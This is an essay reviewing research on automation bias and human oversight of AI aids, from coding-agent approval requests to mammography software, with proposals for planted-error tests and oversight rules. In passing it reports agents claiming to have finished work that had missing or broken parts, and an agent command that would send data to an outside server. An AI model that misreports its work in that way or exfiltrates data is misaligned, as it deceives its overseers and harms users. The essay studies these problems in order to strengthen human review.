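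Whether the request itself shows the danger also matters. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but they approved one harmless-looking command 65% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the request, showed that it would send data to an outside server.

Similar failures occur outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. These figures come only from incidents, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is compared with reading every request.

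Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long respondents had used agents. Perhaps people who give agents more freedom also see more problems.

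### Complacency or a different way of monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users approve more of an agent's work and also intervene more. If people became complacent as they got used to an agent, we would expect them to intervene less.

| Claude Code users | Newer | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
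| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | about 9% |

(A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops. "Newer" means fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and around 10 in the second. The 40% figure is for users with about 750 sessions.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This could be a better use of attention than reading hundreds of requests, most of which are harmless.

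The two trends are real, but they also fit other explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users approve each action partly because that is the default setting. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it. The figures are averages, so the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt the agent.

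Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

Interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval when an action takes effect at once. A user who stops an agent one minute into misunderstanding a task loses only that minute, but a user who sees it delete the wrong folder is too late to prevent the deletion. More developers in Wu and colleagues' survey stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

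So the change may be sensible when a person reviews the direction of the work but complacent when the same person reviews dangerous commands. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That favours automatic approval for most actions, but a missed error does the most harm in the few that are irreversible.

### What a proper test needs

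A convincing test would need known errors at a realistic rate, reviewers who use the agent for a long time, and a comparison with people who work without it. No study so far has all of these.

| | Known errors | Realistic error rate | Months of use | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| GitHub reviews | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's paid testers | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
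| Anthropic's usage data | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers could plant known defects in a team's ordinary agent work, as others have done with mammograms and airport baggage, and have software block any that a reviewer approves. They should randomly assign each defect to appear early or late in the study. The late defects would then be no easier or harder to find than the early ones, so a change in detection could not be due to better agents.

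The realistic error rate is uncertain. In the laboratory experiment, half of the programs that passed the checks were faulty, which is probably far too many. But agents' errors may be much more common than cancers in screening, since 41% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often saw agents claim to have finished work that had missing or broken parts. Auditing a random sample of approved work would give a better estimate. Dangerous commands need a separate and probably much lower rate.

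Six tasks also give very little exposure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or about 500 hours in six months. Over that period, researchers could compare the first month with the sixth and, separately, the start of a day with its end. Growing trust in the agent should show up mainly in the first comparison, and a vigilance decrement mainly in the second.

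Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose each reviewer handles 20 submissions a week for six months and one in 50 contains a planted defect. That is about 10 defects per reviewer, five in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 defects in each half, or roughly 80 reviewers. To find out whether the fall is 10 points larger with the agent than without it, they would need about 155 reviewers in each of the two groups. (Both figures treat each defect as an independent test.)

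"Unaided" is harder to define when the agent has written the whole program. One comparison group could write the programs themselves, which would show whether using the agent leads to more defects overall. Another could review the same code without the agent's explanations or its claim that the work is complete, which would show whether those messages mislead reviewers. The second comparison is closer to how the mammography studies measured automation bias.

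Some research on code review already compares people with and without an aid, though the aid is a model that comments on the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers found more minor problems when they had a model's review, but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time. Counting only the total number of problems found would have made the aid look successful, so a long-run test should record how serious each planted defect is.

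A study should also record how often reviewers reject sound work. Reviewers should not learn which defects they missed until the study is over, because most people who approve an agent's work never find out, and participants in the laboratory experiment nearly doubled their success rate after seeing their results.

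## Measures that reduce over-reliance

Reviewers would never follow wrong advice if they ignored the aid altogether, but they would also lose the benefit of its right advice. A fair test of a remedy therefore has to cover both situations. Suppose a remedy adds *a* percentage points to reviewers' accuracy when the aid is wrong and costs them *b* points when it is right. If the aid is wrong in a share e of cases, the remedy improves accuracy overall when

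e × a > (1 − e) × b

which is the same as saying that e is above b ÷ (a + b). A remedy that adds 20 points and costs five is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong in more than 20% of cases. The same remedy can therefore go from useful to harmful as aids improve, unless the mistakes it prevents are much more serious than the ones it causes.

### Searching before seeing the marks

Marks that appear with an image can influence a reader from the first glance. Kunar tested whether people miss fewer cancers if they search before seeing the marks. In each of two sessions, 20 students judged 1,000 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. In one session the marks appeared immediately, and in the other the students gave an answer, then saw the marks and answered again. They missed 21% of the cancers when they searched first and 29% when the marks appeared immediately, with no measurable difference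 in false alarms.

Searching first helped mainly when the mark was in the wrong place. It made no significant difference when there was no mark. When the mark was correct, students missed more cancers if they searched first (11%) than if they saw the mark at once (6%), possibly because they were reluctant to give up their first answer.

The overall rates seem to weight the three kinds of image equally, although 60 of the 100 cancers had a correct mark. If so, searching first reduced missed cancers only from about 20 to 17, and it would stop helping once the software correctly marked more than about three quarters of the cancers.

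The students' first look lasted little more than a second and their next look half a second, so these figures are weak evidence about radiologists. American rules already require radiologists to view the images before the CAD marks, but knowing that marks will follow may make the first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image before CAD marks appeared than when there was no CAD.

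Making the marks optional had mixed results. In another experiment, students chose after each answer whether to see the marks, and did so for 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. They asked for the marks about equally often whether or not there was a cancer, so they were not reserving them for the images where they needed help. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses, nearly all because they took less than a fifth of a second, so some students were barely looking at the images.

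A more selective design lets readers click on a suspicious place to see the software's rating of that place alone. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided detection of masses at mammography*, compared this design with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 cases, 80 of which had a cancer. At false-alarm rates of up to 20%, they located an average of 57% of the cancers both unaided and with prompts, and 62% with ratings on request.

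An earlier experiment, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, found a larger gain, from 25% to 35%, on cancers that screening had originally missed. Reading time hardly changed. Most of the gain came from five readers who were not radiologists. The four radiologists improved only from 25% to 29%.

With this design, false marks elsewhere in the image can't distract the reader, and the absence of marks can't reassure them. But the software can't reveal a cancer that the reader never noticed. In the earlier experiment, the average reader neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 cancerous regions that the software had found. In both experiments, at least a third of the cases contained a cancer. A reader who sees only one cancer an hour might lose the habit of clicking, much as Kunar's students rarely opened the optional marks.

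### Warnings

A warning is easy to add and requires no change to the software. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) gave 40 students one of two messages before they searched mammograms. One message said that the software's marks greatly help people find cancers. The other said that the marks were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The choice of message had no measurable effect on misses or false alarms.

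A second experiment used stronger messages. Half of the students read that the marks had accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use the marks. The others read that the marks were often wrong, followed by "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned students missed fewer cancers than the first group when the mark was in the wrong place, gave fewer false alarms when a healthy image had a mark, and did about as well when the mark was correct. When the researchers reduced the share of images with cancer from half to 10%, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

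One group was told to use the marks, and this encouragement may explain part of the difference by making those students rely on them more. Including a group that received no message would have settled this. A hospital also would not buy software and then tell its staff to ignore it, so that instruction is impractical. The result may be more useful as a caution about sales material and training that mention only an aid's benefits.

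Warnings seem to work better against false prompts than against missing ones. Similarly, Skitka's training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A wary reviewer can question a false prompt but has no sign that anything is wrong when a prompt is missing.

### Thinking before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the forcing condition, people had to answer before seeing its suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click to ask for it. In other conditions, they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or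 worked without the AI.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row follows from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | Alone | Immediate suggestion | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions on which the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

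Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points when they appeared immediately, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. But forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With these figures, forcing would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were wrong in less than about 21% of cases. That threshold is very rough, because the five-point loss is small enough to be chance.

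The three kinds of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for an answer in advance over making them wait 30 seconds. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could easily pick the one that led to the most over-reliance. People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most from forcing.

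Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing with 214 people, who received plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks had planted errors. One group had to answer questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both, while a control group had no questions.

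Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered them accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if questions, but no group differed significantly from the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group's odds of an accurate judgement were less than half the control group's. The researchers don't resolve this conflict, so the paper is weak evidence that the questions helped.

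The participants had also seen and rated the model's work before they answered the questions, so the experiment did not test whether deciding first helps. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did decide first, and many still let a persuasive adviser change their minds. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the advice, but it does not ensure that they will defend that answer.

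For longer work, producing an answer before seeing the algorithm's can take as much effort as doing the whole job. A programmer who wrote the program first would not need the agent's version. Writing down a few tests before reading the code would take less work. In the gym-billing task, for example, a reviewer could decide in advance that a $50 charge with a $50 refund must come to zero. Such tests might help catch the many silent defects that generic checks missed, but this is a guess based on how those checks failed and has not been tested.

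### Explanations and sources

People might check more if checking took less effort. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the error.

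The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not in the small or medium ones. In small mazes, people could solve the puzzle almost as easily as check the path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce over-reliance, presumably because following them took so much effort. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people also over-relied less when they were paid more for a correct answer. Both findings fit the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when e × d × L > k, because the highlighted path reduces the effort of checking, k, and the higher payment increases the loss from a mistake, L.

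In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance almost disappeared among the 15 people who saw this version. This measure is hard to copy in practice, because software that could detect its own illegal move could usually correct the answer. The explanation of a wrong answer also always contained a visible error in the mazes, whereas a language model can give a smooth argument for a wrong answer without any error that obvious.

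*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. The researchers asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions and showed them a language model's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
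|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare answers when they were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by about 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

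However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When people did click, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% when they did not, but they took about twice as long. More careful people may have clicked more often, which would explain part of the gap. The study's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to pages that do not support an answer could make it seem more credible than it is, especially to people who never open them.

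In a study by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting such contradictions for users. This could help with careless errors, but it would not catch a consistent argument from a false premise.

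### Planted errors

Airports use planted images of weapons both to keep screeners alert and to measure their performance. After the screener decides whether to flag a bag, the software can reveal that the threat was fictional or report a miss. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that such simulated threats are standard practice in airport security.

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare and feedback is scarce. Planting errors makes them more common, which should make reviewers more willing to flag items and slower to stop searching, and it provides feedback that reviewers rarely get from real errors. If feedback covers only the planted errors, though, reviewers learn about their misses but not their false alarms, which would push them further towards flagging everything.

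We can estimate the effect of higher prevalence with the mammogram reader from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 2.82. Suppose a clinic adds 200 planted cancers to the mammograms of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. The reader now sees one cancer for every 35 healthy women instead of one for every 124. If the reader adjusts fully to this change, the criterion falls from 0.23 to about −0.21.

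| Among the 10,000 real women | No planted cancers | 200 planted cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Healthy women recalled | 496 | about 1,140 |

The reader finds about five more cancers but recalls about 640 more healthy women. Planted items could be more worthwhile where false alarms do little harm. A screener who flags a harmless bag delays its owner by a few minutes, while a false recall can mean weeks of worry and a biopsy.

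The calculation leaves out longer searches and practice, both of which could improve d′. It also assumes that reviewers can't recognise planted items. If they can, they may learn to spot the planted errors and get no better at finding real ones.

Researchers have also planted errors in AI output, including dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests and silent defects in its programs. They did this to measure how many errors people miss, not as a routine safeguard. Feedback seemed to help the people who reviewed the agent's programs, but there was no comparison group without feedback.

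Planted errors might also counteract the trust people develop when they learn that an aid is nearly always right, as Jones and colleagues' students did. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and a company plants errors in another 2%, the aid would seem to be wrong in about 3%. Reviewers would then have more reason to check, but they might also reject more of the aid's correct work. The company would need software that blocked every planted error a reviewer approved, because a planted security hole that reached customers would be worse than having no test.

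### Accountability

Accountability, such as an audit or a requirement to justify decisions, makes reviewers bear more of the loss when their errors harm someone else. In the earlier example of a customer's wasted time, the reviewer lost 30 minutes to a miss, but would have had to lose 50 for a 30-second check to be worthwhile.

Suppose the employer's audits catch one miss in 10. To make up the missing 20 minutes on average, the penalty for each miss caught would have to equal 200 minutes of the reviewer's time. If audits caught half of the misses, the penalty could fall to 40 minutes. Frequent audits with mild consequences can therefore provide the same incentive as rare audits with severe ones, and they also produce more feedback.

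The closest evidence on accountability comes from experiments with payments, which suggest modest benefits. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but payment did little to reduce the harm from a language model's wrong advice. Being accountable to a supervisor or a patient may have a different effect from losing a few cents.

Accountability can also lead reviewers to make worse decisions. If an employer penalises misses but not false alarms, the reviewer's safest course is to reject anything doubtful. If it penalises slow work, the safest course is to approve. An audit should therefore include rejected work as well as approved work.

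It also matters whether the reviewer could have caught the error. The students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis had done the check that an auditor would look for. Punishing them would be hard to defend, and the designers would not learn from it how to make the conflict between the readings and the diagnosis easier to notice.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when the two people miss different errors. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 4%. Using the same aid can lead them to miss the same cancers, even if it barely affects how well either reader does alone.

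Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers. An unaided reader misses 12% of the marked ones and 50% of the others. A reader who uses the software misses 10% of the marked ones and 60% of the others. For simplicity, assume that two readers' misses are unrelated within each group and that a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it.

| Per 1,000 cancers | Missed |
|---|---|
| One reader without the aid | 196 |
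| One reader with the aid | 200 |
| Two readers, both without the aid | about 62 |
| Two readers, one with the aid | about 70 |
| Two readers, both with the aid | 80 |

With the aid, a single reader misses four more cancers in 1,000, but a pair misses about 18 more. The aid makes both readers worse at detecting the same cancers, so the second reader is less likely to catch what the first one missed. Most of this loss would not show up in a trial with single readers. In this example, giving the aid to only one of the two readers would prevent more than half of the loss.

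The two unaided readers also miss some of the same cancers, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect. Separate reading can't remove that overlap, but it stops one reader's opinion from influencing the other. When the second reader can see the first reader's decision, as at most English centres in the CO-OPS trial, the second reader can rely on it much as others rely on software.

Kunar cites an experiment in which two people who searched the same mammogram in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. When they searched separately, the benefit came instead from counteracting people's tendency to require stronger evidence before reporting a cancer when cancer is rare. A clinic might therefore have readers judge each case separately, then discuss the ones on which they disagree.

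A formula can also combine a reader's judgement with the software's without showing either to the other. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* averaged readers' unaided suspicion scores with the software's. For the four radiologists, this raised detection from 25% to 33%, compared with 29% when they could consult the software. The other five readers did better consulting the software than with averaging. Neither comparison is conclusive with so few readers. Averaging prevents the software from influencing what the reader sees, but nobody weighs the reasons for a disagreement.

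If two programmers both start reviewing code from an AI agent's summary of its changes, they may overlook the same omission. A company could give one of them only the original request and the code. That reviewer would need longer to understand the change, which is a problem when most developers already say they can't keep up with line-by-line review.

### Working hours and breaks

Breaks are a remedy for vigilance decline. They have no obvious effect on over-reliance, which can be high from the first case. Tired reviewers may rely on an aid more, but the large studies of reading sessions cannot show whether breaks would help with that, because the readers in them had no aid.

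Airport screeners and readers of cervical smears have fixed limits on viewing time, based on the assumption that accuracy falls after a certain period. For mammograms, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues instead suggest letting readers go through up to 200 women's images without interruption if they wish, and take breaks when they choose, because readers in England recalled fewer healthy women as a session went on, with no significant fall in sensitivity.

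They calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start of a session and at the 200th woman would amount to 28,400 recalls. No schedule could avoid that many, because the recall rate is higher at the start of a session and every session has a start. The advice also gives more weight to avoiding false recalls than to a possible small loss of detection, which the English data do not rule out and the Norwegian data suggest.

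Self-chosen breaks seem sensible for expert readers who control their own pace. They are riskier for people who must meet a quota or keep up with a queue, because they may not feel free to stop.

For someone who approves a coding agent's commands, reducing the number of requests may help more than taking a break. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after 50 or more requests, and most requests are harmless. If software approved routine requests, the reviewer would see fewer, and a larger share of them would deserve attention. However, nobody would review a dangerous command that the software misclassified as routine, so this measure replaces one kind of reliance with another.

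### Legal duties to remain aware

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are now due to apply from December 2027.

The experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone is enough to reduce over-reliance. Many of the students tested by Manzey and colleagues accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents did not review actions more closely than the others. Awareness also does not help a reviewer who lacks the time or information to find the error.

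Critics can argue that oversight rules may do harm. A government office might adopt an unreliable system because the law is satisfied once an official approves each decision. If the official then misses an error, the office can keep the system and blame that person instead of those who chose it. On this view, the rule also gives the public a false sense of security.

There is still a good case for keeping human review. Imperfect reviewers stop some errors. Programmers repaired some of the silent defects in a coding agent's work, and Swedish radiologists declined to recall many women whom the software had probably flagged wrongly. A person with authority to overrule the system can also listen to someone who says the decision is wrong. Removing the reviewer would give up these benefits without making the system more accurate.

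The criticism is strongest against rules that treat the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety. A stricter rule could require organisations to measure how many known errors their reviewers catch in ordinary work. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 40% of the errors, 3% of decisions are still wrong after review. A regulator can then ask whether that error rate is acceptable for a loan, a diagnosis or an arrest. A test with 100 planted errors would show that the reviewers' true detection rate is roughly between 30 and 50%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is far more informative than a certificate saying that the reviewers had learned about automation bias.
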